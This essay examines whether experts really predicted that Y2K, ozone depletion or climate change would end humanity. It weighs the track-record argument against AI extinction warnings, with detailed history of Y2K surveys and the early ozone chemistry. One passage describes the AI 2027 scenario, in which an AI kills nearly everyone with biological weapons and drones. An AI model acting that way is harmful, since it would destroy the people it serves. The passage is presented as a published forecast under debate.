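# Did Experts Ever Predict That Y2K, Ozone Depletion or Climate Change Would End Humanity?

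## The argument from failed predictions of doom

Some of the people who build artificial intelligence (AI), and many who study it, think it could kill every human. A common reply is that experts have predicted the end of the world before, and the world is still here. The examples often given are Y2K, ozone depletion and climate change. Y2K was a fault in computer systems that stored years as two digits and so could misread 2000 as 1900. Ozone depletion is the damage that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals once common in spray cans and refrigerators, did to the layer of gas that shields the Earth's surface from most of the sun's ultraviolet light. Climate change is the warming caused mainly by burning coal, oil and gas.

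According to the track-record argument, earlier warnings of doom like these were false, so a new one about AI is probably false too.

### How its proponents put it

James A. Lewis makes a strong form of this argument in *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, a commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. He calls AI "the latest in a series of panics" and says every one of them was mistaken. As evidence, he lists predictions that failed. The New Republic announced an age of famine in 1964. Writers in the early 1970s thought the Earth could not sustain four billion people, and it now holds eight billion. A pundit warned in 2019 that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions in a short time, but Covid-19, by Lewis's figure, killed seven million in three years. He makes one exception, for nuclear war, which he considers a real existential threat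 and the precursor of today's imaginary ones. Lewis does not examine whether or how an AI system could cause a catastrophe. He assumes the warnings are wrong and asks why people make them, so his case rests mostly on the earlier failed predictions.

Ben Landau-Taylor's version, published in April 2026 as Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, is longer and more careful. It covers the fear of bombing between the world wars, fallout, nuclear winter, overpopulation, exhausted resources, pollution, global warming and, finally, AI. He writes that "the demand for techno-apocalypses is much greater than the supply", and he thinks most of these fears share a life cycle. Intellectuals describe a process that would destroy civilisation if it went to its extreme, and they usually reason soundly. Some of them then vividly describe it happening within a decade or two, on looser assumptions. Activists,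 journalists and novelists drop the caveats. After twenty or thirty years the public loses interest, though nobody has refuted the idea. Landau-Taylor thinks the mistake is to move from "possible in principle" to "soon". But he also says that each prediction has its own reasoning and should be judged on its technical merits. He uses the record as a reason to demand a complete argument before believing in the next apocalypse, which is a much weaker claim than that the record refutes it.

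Most versions of the argument are much shorter. Sarah Guo, founder of the venture capital firm Conviction, told a panel at The New York Times' DealBook Summit that "everything from trains to electricity was considered the end of the world". In *What can we expect from the 2020s?*, the psychologist Steven Pinker lists "a civilisation-ending Y2K bug", a third world war and the population bomb among the predicted catastrophes he has lived through. The Irish Times' *AI is the latest obsession of the doomsday merchants* mentions the climate and includes "worldwide incineration due to a depleted ozone layer" among earlier scares. The newspaper's column returned to the theme in October 2026 with *AI apocalypse?*. By then conservative American websites were also using the comparison, and headlines such as Strom's *The AI Doom Is Y2K, Climate Change, and COVID* (2026) and PJ Media's *AI Is Going to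 Destroy Us All* (2026) fit the whole argument into one line.

A narrower version of the argument concerns only AI. Kevin Roose, the journalist who moderated Guo's panel, said there that AI safety advocates have a "crying wolf problem" because companies keep releasing AI systems and none has ended the world.

### Three claims in one

The track-record argument bundles together three claims, and each of them can be true while the others are false:

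1. Experts predicted that the earlier danger would cause human extinction.
2. The prediction failed.
3. Therefore the new warning will probably fail as well.

The first claim can be checked by looking up who said what. It fails if the people who spoke of extinction were not experts, or if the experts were speaking of something milder. Humanity's survival does not settle the second claim, because people may have prevented a predicted disaster by acting on the warning. The Irish Times column, for example, lists the ozone layer among the false dooms and then, a few lines later, credits a 1987 international agreement with the ozone layer's recovery. The third claim is an inference, and whether it is sound is a separate question from the history.

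Y2K looks like the best case for the second claim, because the predictions came with a date. An essay from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, mocks forecasters who keep their timing vague and credits Y2K forecasters with a story "specific enough to be proved wrong", but it also says the problem "wasn't altogether imaginary".

### Serious harm, collapse, extinction

"Doom" can mean serious harm, collapse or extinction, in increasing order of severity. Serious harm means deaths, illness or economic loss, possibly on a very large scale, in a world whose institutions still work. Collapse means the lasting breakdown of government, supply and public order over a large region or the whole world, with survivors. Extinction means the death of every human being. Even a disaster that killed half of humanity would be far from extinction, because it would leave about four billion people,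 roughly the world's population in the early 1970s, which pessimists at the time thought too large.

Each rung needs more evidence than the one below it, because the forecaster must show why the damage would not stop at the lower one. Most of the list in the CSIS commentary sits low on the ladder. A famine is serious harm and perhaps, in places, collapse. The pandemic forecast was of tens of millions of deaths, and a pandemic did come within a year or so, though Lewis disputes its size. Some popular comparisons do not concern mass death. Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher and a sceptic about AI doom, has compared fear of AI with old fears of coffee. The blogger algon33 points out that the people who warned about coffee houses, power looms and television were predicting social change, and that much of what they feared happened, such as coffee houses producing revolutionaries and machines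 putting textile workers out of work.

"Existential risk" is a term from philosophy that covers more than one rung of the ladder. It means a risk of extinction, or of a permanent loss of most of what humanity could become. A future in which machines permanently controlled billions of people would count, even if nobody had died. Surveys of AI researchers often use this wider idea. In defence of AI warnings, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences. Over half gave at least a 10 percent chance to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Because that wording combines two outcomes, we can't tell how much of the 10 percent a respondent assigned to extinction. Other writers use "existential" even more loosely. Lewis applies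 it to a nuclear war that would have killed hundreds of millions of people and destroyed entire economies, which describes collapse.

### Four ways to assert an outcome

Forecasters can present the same outcome as what they expect, as what will happen under some condition, as a worst case, or as having a stated probability. Palladium quotes two British politicians from 1932. Stanley Baldwin, a former prime minister, expected the next war to be one in which "European civilisation is wiped out, as it will be", above all by air power. Clement Attlee, a later prime minister, made his prediction conditional, saying that "unless air warfare is restrained, civilisation will be wiped out". In 1930 the novelist Olaf Stapledon wrote that the decay and collapse of civilisation "must be faced as at least a possibility". This is a worst case, which a forecaster cannot rule out but does not necessarily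 expect. In debates about AI, forecasters usually state a probability.

Here is one warning in all four forms, with what the Second World War showed about each. The war came, air forces bombed cities on a huge scale, and European civilisation survived.

| Way of asserting | The warning | After 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected | The next war will destroy European civilisation. | False. |
| Conditional on inaction | Unless governments restrain bombing, the next war will destroy European civilisation. | False: governments did not restrain it, and civilisation survived. |
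| Worst case | The next war could destroy European civilisation. | Not contradicted. |
| Stated probability | There is a one-in-ten chance that the next war will destroy European civilisation. | Not contradicted: the forecaster gave survival nine chances in ten. |

Attlee's conditional warning could be tested only because nobody heeded it. If governments had abolished bombers and Europe had then come through a war intact, no one could have told whether he was right.

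The last two forms are hard to prove wrong, and sceptics complain about this with some justice. Landau-Taylor observes that scrupulous writers who speak only of possible scenarios can never be publicly wrong. The political scientist John Mueller (2026) makes the same complaint about probabilities in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*. He contrasts them with the prediction of Hans Morgenthau, a prominent scholar of international politics, who declared in 1979 that the world was "moving ineluctably" towards a nuclear third world war and that nothing could prevent it. Morgenthau's credibility suffered as the years went by. But people who now give AI a 10 percent chance of wiping out humanity within a decade, Mueller argues, will be able to say they were "90 percent right" if everyone is still alive. His complaint is partly fair. Survival is the likely outcome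 under a 10 percent forecast, so it does little to refute the forecast, but it doesn't earn the forecaster much credit either.

A probability also needs a clearly stated event. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) collects estimates of "p(doom)", the field's slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe. They range from AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99 percent down to LeCun's view that doom is much less likely than nuclear holocaust. Elon Musk's figure is around 20 percent. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has given 10 to 25 percent, but for a "catastrophic outcome", which may be less severe than extinction. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, says 10 to 20 percent and adds that anyone who offers such a number is "really just making a wild guess".

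Audiences can hear a different claim from the one a forecaster made. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a former employee of OpenAI and Anthropic, told the television presenter Anderson Cooper that the human species might not be here in five years. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied with *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026). The title denies a flat prediction, but Coxon had said only that this might happen. Giving a number does not necessarily prevent the problem. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) compares a one-in-ten estimate from an AI laboratory to Boeing's head of safety announcing those odds for its next generation of aircraft, and reports that people outside the laboratories increasingly hear a safety alarm.

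Critics can also misreport a forecast's date. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander and others published in April 2025, has an ending in which an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030 and hunts down the survivors with drones. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, reports that Alexander puts the chance of extinction by AI between one in five and one in three. Pinker then gives the date as 2027, which he says was the forecasters' "modal (most likely) year". That was their most likely year for the arrival of artificial general intelligence, a system about as capable as people at all kinds of tasks. Their median dates for its arrival ran from 2028 to 2032, and the killing in their scenario comes three years after 2027. Humanity's survival to 1 January 2028 would therefore not show that the forecast of extinction had failed.

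### Who counts as an expert

A feared chain of events usually starts with a technical problem and ends with how people respond to it, and hardly anyone has studied the whole chain. A programmer who has read a payroll system's code can tell what it will do with the year 00, but may know no more than anyone else about whether a month without wages or electricity would lead to riots or to neighbours sharing generators. A chemist can measure how fast chlorine destroys ozone without having any special insight into whether governments will ban the source of the chlorine.

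So a person counts as an expert only on the links in the chain that he or she has researched or worked on. Baldwin, a career politician, was not an expert on what bombs do to cities, though he cited distinguished airmen. Paul Ehrlich, whose famine forecasts appear on many sceptics' lists, was a zoologist. Morgenthau is a stronger example for the sceptics, because he studied the causes of war and made his forecast without hedging. But he forecast a nuclear war, and whether anyone would survive it is a separate question for other experts.

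With AI, even the technical links are in dispute. The science writer Philip Ball (2026) argues in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* that working in the AI industry makes people less reliable commentators on it. Alexander answers such suspicions by citing the 2024 survey, whose respondents were mostly academics without a company affiliation. Their conference papers show that they understand some part of how AI systems work, but are weak evidence that they know how governments, armies or markets would behave around a much more powerful system. Marcus sensibly says that Coxon, an insider for three years, can testify to what people in the laboratories think, but that some of his claims about the future lie outside his expertise.

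### Railways and electricity

Guo's two examples are the easiest to check, and they fail at the first claim. An informal search found no credible person who expected trains or electric current to end the human race. Keyword searches can miss an obscure pamphlet, but Landau-Taylor, who shares much of Guo's scepticism, reached a similar conclusion. In Palladium, he finds no popular fear of a technological apocalypse in the early Industrial Revolution, and none from the 1860s, when trains and then electric light entered city dwellers' daily lives. He dates the first such fear to the aftermath of the First World War.

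People did fear both technologies. Victorian doctors speculated in medical journals that the jolting and speed of trains injured the brain, and newspapers reported on "railway madmen" who attacked fellow passengers. Some by-laws confined "insane persons" to a separate carriage. A sceptic may fairly cite the doctors' theory as an expert mistake, but it concerned harm to individual passengers, not human extinction.

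The fear of electricity had a better basis. In 1889 John Feeks, a lineman in New York, touched what should have been a low-voltage telegraph wire and died at once. His body hung smouldering in the cables for most of an hour, and New Yorkers demanded that the companies bury their wires. At about the same time Thomas Edison, who sold direct current, campaigned to persuade the public that his rival George Westinghouse's alternating current was deadly. Edison stood to profit from the claim, but he also seems to have believed it. All of this belongs on the bottom rung of the ladder.

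The closest thing to a prediction of doom that Landau-Taylor finds in the period is the "coal question", the worry that coal would run out and industrial civilisation would collapse. Intellectuals knew the idea well, but the public took almost no notice. The danger these intellectuals had in mind was a future without enough fuel to run the trains.

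## Y2K: what specialists expected and who predicted collapse

Most people who worked on Y2K expected something between a nuisance and a recession with shortages. A minority, including some respected programmers, expected society to collapse. At least one newsletter essay raised the possibility of human extinction.

For Y2K to end humanity, wrong dates would have had to stop important computers, the failures would have had to spread through power, banking and supply until public order broke down, and then something would have had to kill the survivors. Almost nobody in the field disputed that computers would get dates wrong, but people disagreed about how far the damage would spread.

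### What the fault did

The Y2K fault began as a way to save space. Before computers, offices kept records on punch cards, which had 80 columns and held about one character in each, so it was natural to leave the century out of dates. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, gave this account in a collection of specialists' memories of Y2K that Columbia Engineering published twenty years later. Early computers copied the layout of the cards, and memory was so expensive that the practice continued. According to Time's *The History and the Hype*, the programmer Bob Bemer published the earliest warnings, in 1971 and 1979, and was ridiculed.

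A two-digit year causes trouble when a program subtracts one date from another. Someone born in 1965 turned 35 in 2000, but 00 minus 65 is minus 65. *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, published by the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem in February 1999, gave the example of a faulty program that could count the seven years from July 1998 to July 2005 as 93. A program that received such a number might crash or print something obviously wrong. It might also store the bad result, and errors could pile up for a long time before anyone noticed.

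Programs that handled future dates began failing years before 2000. Martyn Thomas, who led Y2K teams for the consulting firm Deloitte, remembers that in the late 1980s a British grocer, probably Marks & Spencer, received tinned meat with a use-by date of 01/00. The grocer's software read this as January 1900 and rejected the meat as more than 80 years old. The grocer reordered, and the same thing happened.

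A programmer could fix each date fairly easily by expanding the year to four digits, or by keeping two and adding a rule that 00 to 50 meant 2000 to 2050. Finding every date was the hard part. Peter de Jager, the Canadian programmer who did most to publicise the fault, points out that a bank might run more than 50,000 programs, many of which fed their results to others. Changing the year format in one program meant changing the programs that used its results, and sometimes a supplier's program as well.

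Chips inside machinery were another worry. William Pinson, who managed the upgrade for a maker of oil-drilling equipment, recalls that the clock chips in older computers counted years in two digits, so even a computer with corrected software might need a new chip. But many systems never had the fault. In *The Y2K Phenomenon*, an essay from before 2000, a sceptical programmer observed that many computers do not store dates as decimal digits. Nor was a chip failure necessarily dangerous. De Jager told IT World Canada that if a fire-control system connected to a lift malfunctioned, the lift would behave as if there were a fire and go to the ground floor. He complained that the press described the lifts as plummeting instead.

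### Why linked systems alarmed people

Suppose a city depends on 100 computer systems, each of which has a 99 percent chance of working on 1 January 2000 and fails independently of the others. The chance that all 100 work is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 percent. So the city will probably have at least one failure, even though each system is very reliable.

A man posting as Dr. Roger Altman used this kind of reasoning on an online Y2K forum in January 1999, in a post that Kevin Shay later included in his archive *On This Day Pre-Y2K*. Even when he assumed absurdly optimistic success rates, Altman calculated that critical failures were virtually certain. He wrote that if sewage stayed in the cities, riots and disease would follow, and that the failure of almost any other system could cause a similar calamity. He imagined anthropologists of the twenty-second century studying the remains,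 so he evidently expected some people to survive.

The arithmetic is correct, but it gives the chance of at least one failure, and a city can cope with one failure. In the example, the chance that five or more of the 100 systems fail is only about one in 300. Something is always broken in a large city, and this doesn't make it collapse. Clifford Stoll, an astronomer and a vocal critic of the Y2K alarm, similarly argued that computers had reported wrong dates and times throughout the 1980s and 1990s without serious consequences.

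The calculation also treats every failure as equally bad and leaves out repair. A shop whose till stops can write receipts by hand. The Senate committee estimated that recovering from the failure of a critical business system would take 3 to 15 days on average. An outage that long could bankrupt a weak company and perhaps kill patients in a hospital. But society would break down only if essential services stayed down for longer than people could manage without them.

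People who worried about Y2K had a better argument, which was that the failures would not be independent, as the calculation assumes. Millions of programs had the same fault, and much of it would strike on the same night. That makes a cluster of failures more likely than one in 300, and the people who would normally repair one system might be busy with another. In a survey in early 1999, one professional complained that many emergency plans assumed a single failure and relied on extra staff, who might be too few if several systems failed together. Another respondent wrote that the holes that sank the Titanic added up to about one square metre, far less than 1 percent of the hull.

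The people who expected the worst, known online as "doomers", thought banking, utilities and telecommunications were the most important industries and called them the "Iron Triangle". Shay explains in his *Y2K Glossary* that they believed the failure of any one would bring down the other two. Whether they were right to fear collapse therefore depended largely on the condition of those industries.

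### The Senate committee's findings

The Senate Special Committee's February 1999 report was fairly reassuring about electricity, banking and telephones. Only about half of the country's 3,200 electric utilities had finished their repairs by December 1998. The committee expected parts of the power system to fail, but it thought a long nationwide blackout unlikely and local or regional ones possible. Regulators had given satisfactory ratings to 95 percent of banks and similar institutions. Telephone companies had tested more than 80 percent of the public network and considered it ready.

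Other sectors looked worse. The committee cited an estimate that 64 percent of hospitals had no plans to test their repairs, and a survey in which more than 40 percent of small businesses planned to do nothing. It was unsure whether some towns could keep their emergency telephone lines working. Venezuela and Saudi Arabia, two of the largest suppliers of American oil imports, were 12 to 18 months behind the United States. The committee expected some significant disruptions, but it wrote that talk of "the death of civilization" had been greatly exaggerated and that it had "no data to suggest" a nationwide social or economic collapse. It repeated the common advice to prepare as if for a winter storm.

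The committee's lack of data pointing to collapse did not rule collapse out, and the committee admitted that its data were poor. Most organisations had assessed themselves, which it compared to letting students grade their own tests. Tom Atlee, who ran a website on how communities could prepare, based his fears on this weakness. He conceded that the list of known Y2K failures was "neither long nor convincingly threatening", but he was haunted by the number of reasons to distrust good news. Managers made reports sound better as they passed them upward, and agencies improved their figures by removing hundreds of systems from the list of critical ones.

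Atlee had a point about the reports, and several professionals described the same tricks from the inside. But people could not learn how serious the problem was just by distrusting good news. The number of systems already failing was a better guide, since many programs had to handle dates in 2000 long before the year began. Thomas watched for these failures, and by mid-1999 he was fairly confident because they had not multiplied as the date approached. He still filled his baths with water and stored dried food, since he would have felt very silly if a Y2K expert's family had run out.

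Official warnings had been darker a year earlier. In 1998 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, warned that the public faced a risk of severe disruption to critical services. The Co-Intelligence Institute, which Atlee co-founded, collected that warning and others like it. The same year Robert Bennett, the Republican senator who led the Senate committee, told the National Press Club that unless people fixed the problem, it was a "possibility" that "civilization as we know it" might end. Art Levine recalled the remark in The American Prospect. Bennett was describing a conditional worst case rather than predicting collapse, but he had access to the best information.

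The committee grew calmer as repairs progressed. In September 1999, it forecast "more inconveniences than tragedies" (quoted in Gallup, 1999).

### A survey of the professionals

The Washington D.C. Year 2000 Group had about 2,000 members, including programmers, managers, consultants and lawyers. Its co-chair, Bruce Webster, sent out a questionnaire in February 1999 and got 337 usable replies. Respondents used a scale from 0 to 10. The group had published a version of this scale by January, when a member of the Y2K forum copied it into a post. Shay's *On This Day Pre-Y2K* reproduces the post. The man thought the scale was far too mild and preferred the Easterbrook scale, which also ran from 0 to 10 but ended in a worse outcome. Both scales are shown below in shortened form.

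| Score | Washington group | Easterbrook scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No real impact | Nothing happens |
| 1 | Some businesses affected locally | Minor recession |
| 2 | Many businesses significantly affected | Good-sized recession |
| 3 | Markets fall by 20 percent or more | Large recession; a tenth of businesses fail |
| 4 | Slowdown, rising unemployment | Larger recession; government partly ineffective |
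| 5 | Mild recession, isolated shortages, bank runs | Depression; 20 percent unemployment |
| 6 | Strong recession, local disorder | Part of the world economy collapses |
| 7 | Political crises, regional shortages and disorder | The whole world economy collapses |
| 8 | Depression, crippled infrastructure, local martial law | Some return to pre-industrial life |
| 9 | Supply collapses; widespread disorder and martial law | Limited wars, widespread loss of life |
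| 10 | The US government collapses; possible famine | Military conquest leading to nuclear winter |

Webster found two large, overlapping groups. The optimists usually answered between 1 and 3, and the pessimists between 3 and 7. About 15 percent, or some 50 people, answered between 8 and 10, and Webster called them "apocalyptic". He gave USA Today rounder numbers, saying that about 45 percent expected a bump in the road, about 45 percent a significant impact, and about 10 percent "the end of the world as we know it".

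Answers to narrower questions show what the middle of the group expected. Forty-five percent expected a mild recession lasting six months, and 42 percent expected scattered supply and utility problems for at least two weeks. Thirty percent thought at least one major government agency, such as the tax service, would fail. Respondents were more pessimistic about machines and institutions than about people, and most doubted that system failures would lead to social breakdown. Sixty-five percent chose a score of 4 or more for infrastructure, while 65 percent chose 4 or less for social impact.

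This survey is good evidence for the sceptics' claim that experts predicted disaster over Y2K. Up to 15 percent of a professional group expected something close to collapse or worse, and they were wrong. The survey doesn't support the claim that experts predicted extinction. The worst answer available, a 10, was the fall of one government with possible famine. A respondent who feared extinction could only have chosen 10, so the survey can't rule out that anyone feared it, but the two main groups were far below the top of the scale.

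The 15 percent is also not a safe estimate for Y2K specialists in general. The respondents had chosen to join a group devoted to the problem, and only about one member in six sent a usable reply. People who thought their systems were in good order had less reason to join or reply. Some members were consultants who earned their living from Y2K. But many respondents had seen unfinished repairs that their employers were hiding from the public. John Koskinen, who led the government's preparations, dismissed such surveys because so much work was still under way. He expected "glitches lasting hours".

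### De Jager, Yourdon, North and Yardeni

Peter de Jager's reputation for predicting doom comes largely from a headline. In 1993 the trade newspaper Computerworld published his article on the Y2K fault as "Doomsday 2000". He later told IT World Canada that he had not chosen the title and that the article was "rather boring", though its language was strong. He wrote of the computer industry, "What we have delivered is a catastrophe". The catastrophe he described was a repair bill of billions of dollars. In 1995 he would have refused to fly on New Year's Eve 1999, because he expected delays on the ground. By 1999 he thought programmers had fixed most of the problems, and he spent that night on a flight from Chicago to London.

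News organisations had little use for him when he wasn't warning of trouble. In 1999 the BBC offered to send a crew to interview him at Heathrow, but only if he was going to say that things were wrong. The Toronto Star wanted to photograph him with his survival gear and lost interest when he said he had none.

Ed Yourdon is a much better example for the sceptics. He was a programmer and a respected author on software, and he wrote the bestselling *Time Bomb 2000* with his daughter Jennifer. In March 1998 he predicted, without attaching a condition or a probability, that New York, Chicago and a dozen other American cities would look like Beirut in January 2000, and that the US government as people knew it would fail. He had moved from New York to rural New Mexico and was storing a year's worth of food. He softened his forecast in October 1999. Yourdon knew a great deal about why software projects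 run late, so he had good reason to doubt that the repairs would be finished, but he was no expert on what happens in cities during a crisis.

Gary North had no such technical standing. He was a historian who published a financial newsletter and had founded the Institute for Christian Economics. In *Y2K scenario* he forecast economic and social upheaval beginning in 1999. On late-night radio he predicted "a collapse of Western civilization if the power grid does go down", and said he could see no reason why it wouldn't. Levine quotes him as having hoped all his adult life to see the system brought down, and reports that he wanted religious rule in its place. Time noted that North advised readers to buy gold and find a remote cabin while selling them two years of his newsletter for $225. Thomas Ice, a religious writer hostile to North, says he predicted 1.5 billion deaths, which would have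 been about a quarter of humanity.

Edward Yardeni, chief economist at Deutsche Bank Securities, put the chance of a global recession at 70 percent. *Y2K and Believing in Software Practice*, a column in the leading computing magazine Communications of the ACM, later argued that Yardeni had no apparent background in software and so no basis for any forecast, good or bad. The column was right that he could not judge how many programs would fail, but given that number, he would have been better placed than a programmer to predict the effect on the economy. A global recession, which happens every decade or so, is also far from doomsday.

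The columnist had another explanation for the real software experts who expected disaster. Companies call in famous consultants when projects are already in trouble, so after years of this work a consultant may come to believe that programmers in general are incompetent. Y2K would be a disaster only if programmers were too incompetent to fix it. This explanation fits Yourdon well, but the columnist was writing after the date had passed quietly, when it was easy to have faith in programmers. The historian Zachary Loeb argues against this kind of hindsight in *Approaching Midnight* (2023). He thinks the anxious forecasts came from genuine uncertainty, when people were discovering how much they depended on computers.

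### What the public expected

Polls from the time do not support Columbia Engineering's claim, in its introduction to its specialists' memories of Y2K, that "we were all pretty sure the world was going to end", or at least civilisation. Gallup asked Americans several times in the thirteen months before 1 January 2000 what they expected and what they planned to do.

| Poll | Y2K will cause major problems | It will cause total economic breakdown | Stockpiling food and water, or planning to |
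|---|---|---|---|
| December 1998 | 34% | 4% | 26% |
| March 1999 | 21% | not asked | 39% |
| August 1999 | 11% | 2% | 36% |
| November 1999 | 12% | not asked | 40% |
| December 1999 | 7% | 1% | 42% |

Between December 1998 and August 1999, the share of people who expected Y2K to cause disasters that could cost lives fell from 6 to 3 percent, while the share who had heard a great deal about Y2K rose from 39 to 67 percent. The public was calmer than the professionals in Washington. In March 1999, about the time Webster was collecting his replies, 77 percent of Americans expected minor problems or none.

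Storing food is a cheap precaution against an unlikely event, and officials had recommended it, so the growth in stockpiling is consistent with these figures. Gallup also got much higher numbers when it read out a list of precautions than when it asked people to name their own. In December 1999, only 20 percent mentioned food without prompting. Gallup reported in *Public Skepticism About Extent of Y2K Computer Problems Proves Accurate* that, three days before the end of the year, 37 percent thought major disruption from computer errors was likely, while 61 percent expected a terrorist attack.

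Part of the false memory may come from the phrase "the end of the world as we know it", which was so common in Y2K discussions that people shortened it to TEOTWAWKI. It usually meant the breakdown of society, and sometimes less. In February 1999 a contributor to one online discussion described what it meant to him, in a post that Shay also included in *On This Day Pre-Y2K*. His list included unemployment near 25 percent, a 20 percent fall in national output and one-year-old Lexus cars for sale at $5,000, conditions roughly like those of the Great Depression. Without the words "as we know it", the phrase becomes a prediction that the world would end, which nobody in that discussion was making.

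### The essay that raised extinction

Yet at least one Y2K writer did mean extinction. An essay in issue 103 of the DC Y2K Weather Report told readers to prepare for "the total extinction of the entire human race". The essayist called this a "very real possibility", and said that he was being optimistic and was not some kind of nut. Cory Hamasaki, a mainframe programmer, published the newsletter, which carried essays by him and others. The journalist Declan McCullagh quoted the essay in *Y2K predictions, from Cory Hamasaki's newsletter*, a selection of its forecasts that he sent to his mailing list on 3 January 2000.

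McCullagh does not name the essayist. The most likely candidate, though this is a guess, is Ivan Mingham, a programmer known as Infomagic after his email provider. Mingham was so gloomy that people used his nickname as a unit of pessimism, and another writer in Hamasaki's newsletter expected the world to get "Infomagic blasted". Shay's glossary describes Mingham as predicting, with great certainty, that most of the world's population would die, while the essayist in issue 103 raised the death of everyone only as a possibility. The same man could have written both if he expected most people to die and feared that everyone would.

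Mingham expected Y2K to start a "devolutionary spiral", in which each breakdown would cause others until the world had lost most of the technical and social progress of several centuries. The Earth's "carrying capacity", the number of people it can support, would fall, and billions would starve. Even if all of this had happened, it would not follow that everyone would die. If the Earth could suddenly feed only one billion people instead of six, five billion might die, but there would be enough food for the last billion. Several hundred million people lived on Earth before the Industrial Revolution, without computers. To kill everyone, the collapse would have had to set off something else, such as a war or a plague that reached every remote farm and island.

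At least one person did connect Y2K with extinction. But the clearest example is a worst-case scenario in a small newsletter, by a writer whose name and expertise are uncertain.

### Precautions against a false nuclear alarm

Nuclear war was the most obvious catastrophe that Y2K might have triggered. In *Y2K*, the television journalist Bob Cringely reviewed predictions that included a Y2K-triggered war that only cockroaches would survive. Military specialists took a less extreme version of this danger seriously.

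They worried more that a computer would report an attack that was not happening than that it would launch a missile by itself. Computers had reported false attacks before, for other reasons. In 1979 someone mistakenly loaded a training tape simulating a massive Soviet first strike into a computer at the American command centre in Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado. Missile crews strapped themselves in and prepared to launch. According to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (2000), American leaders discovered the mistake when they looked at the raw data from their early-warning satellites.

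Y2K could have made such a mistake more likely and harder to recognise. The Federation of American Scientists warned of "unprecedented stress" on the American command systems during 2000. Operators routinely deal with minor glitches, but now they would have to consider whether Y2K had caused each one, and they might trust their equipment less just when they needed it. American specialists worried more about Russian computers than about their own. According to Time's *U.S. Missile Specialists Start Worrying About Y2K and the Bomb*, they feared that Russian screens might go dark or falsely show an American launch.

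Their solution was to let Russian officers monitor American missile-warning data. On 13 September 1999 the two countries' defence ministers, William Cohen and Igor Sergeyev, agreed to set up a temporary Center for Year 2000 Strategic Stability at Peterson Air Force Base in Colorado. Linda Kozaryn (1999), in *US and Russia Will Share Early Warning Missile Launch Data*, reported that the Americans would also share information about other alarming events, such as airspace violations. If a computer in Russia showed an attack, the Russian officers in Colorado could check the American data and call home on a hotline before anyone ordered a response.

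Specialists disagreed about how much danger remained. Bruce Blair, a former Air Force officer who had manned a missile silo in the 1970s, told The Washington Times (1999) that Y2K clearly raised the likelihood of a launch in response to a false signal, but that the systems would probably "fail safe and not fail deadly". The Pentagon said there was no chance of a deadly miscalculation, though it still staffed the joint centre in Colorado. The Jamestown Foundation's *Joint Russian-U.S. Military Effort Reflects Ongoing Tensions* reports that nineteen Russian officers watched for missiles there alongside American officers over the New Year, while their governments quarrelled over the war in Chechnya.

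## Ozone depletion: what chemists feared and what they calculated

The chemists who first warned about the ozone layer expected skin cancer, eye damage and harm to plants. Their original papers contain no forecast of human extinction, though one of the chemists, Sherwood Rowland, told his wife that his results might mean the end of the world.

An ozone molecule has three oxygen atoms, one more than a molecule of the oxygen people breathe. Ozone forms mostly in the stratosphere, which lies between about 15 and 50 kilometres up. Strong ultraviolet light there splits ordinary oxygen molecules, and the loose atoms join other oxygen molecules to make ozone. Ozone makes up about three parts per million of the stratosphere, but it absorbs most of the ultraviolet light that would harm living things.

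For ozone loss to end humanity, a pollutant would have to reach the stratosphere and destroy ozone faster than sunlight replaces it. Enough extra ultraviolet light would then have to reach Earth's surface to injure people, crops and plankton, the tiny organisms on which most sea life feeds. Finally, the injuries or the loss of food would have to kill everyone. Chemists could calculate the early steps, but the later ones required the expertise of doctors and biologists.

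### The dispute over supersonic aircraft

The first alarm concerned aircraft exhaust. During the 1960s the US government paid for the development of a supersonic airliner designed to cruise in the stratosphere, at about 20 kilometres. Most opponents objected to the cost, the engine noise and the sonic booms. But in May 1970 Russell Train, chairman of the Council on Environmental Quality, told a congressional committee that a fleet of 500 such aircraft could eventually raise the amount of water in the stratosphere by as much as 50 to 100 percent, and that the water would destroy some of the ozone.

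According to *The Supersonic Transport*, a history of the project, people had until then dismissed such worries as far-out scare stories. Senator Barry Goldwater continued to dismiss them. He said he was frightened by the number of prominent scientists who lent their names to "far-fetched and hypothetical possibilities", and he compared their methods with earlier campaigns against nuclear tests. Congress ended the project in the spring of 1971, mainly because it wanted to spend the money on other priorities.

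As the project was nearing its end, a chemist realised that the specialists had been worrying about the wrong part of the exhaust. A government panel met in Boulder, Colorado, on 18 and 19 March 1971 to discuss water vapour. A Boeing researcher had calculated that water from a large fleet would remove 3.8 percent of the ozone. Two other scientists, Park and London, added as an afterthought that nitrogen oxides, which form when an engine heats air, would remove 1.8 percent.

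Harold Johnston of the University of California, Berkeley, had spent his career measuring how nitrogen oxides react. He noticed that Park and London had used a rate for one well-known reaction that was 10,000 times too high. The mistake made nitrogen oxides appear to produce a great deal of ozone, which hid the ozone they destroyed. *Harold S. Johnston*, a biographical memoir (Somorjai, 2016), includes a former student's account of the rough calculation Johnston did at the meeting, which gave an ozone loss of about 50 percent. Johnston moved that the panel regard nitrogen oxides as potentially important, but the panel voted the motion down.

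Nitrogen oxides destroy so much ozone because the reaction does not use them up. A molecule of nitric oxide takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, leaving ordinary oxygen. It then passes that atom to a loose oxygen atom, forming another molecule of ordinary oxygen, and can react with more ozone. In the June 1971 report *Catalytic Reduction of Stratospheric Ozone by Nitrogen Oxides*, Johnston calculated that 30 parts per billion of nitrogen oxides, an amount that an earlier study had called negligible, would cut the ozone overhead by about half.

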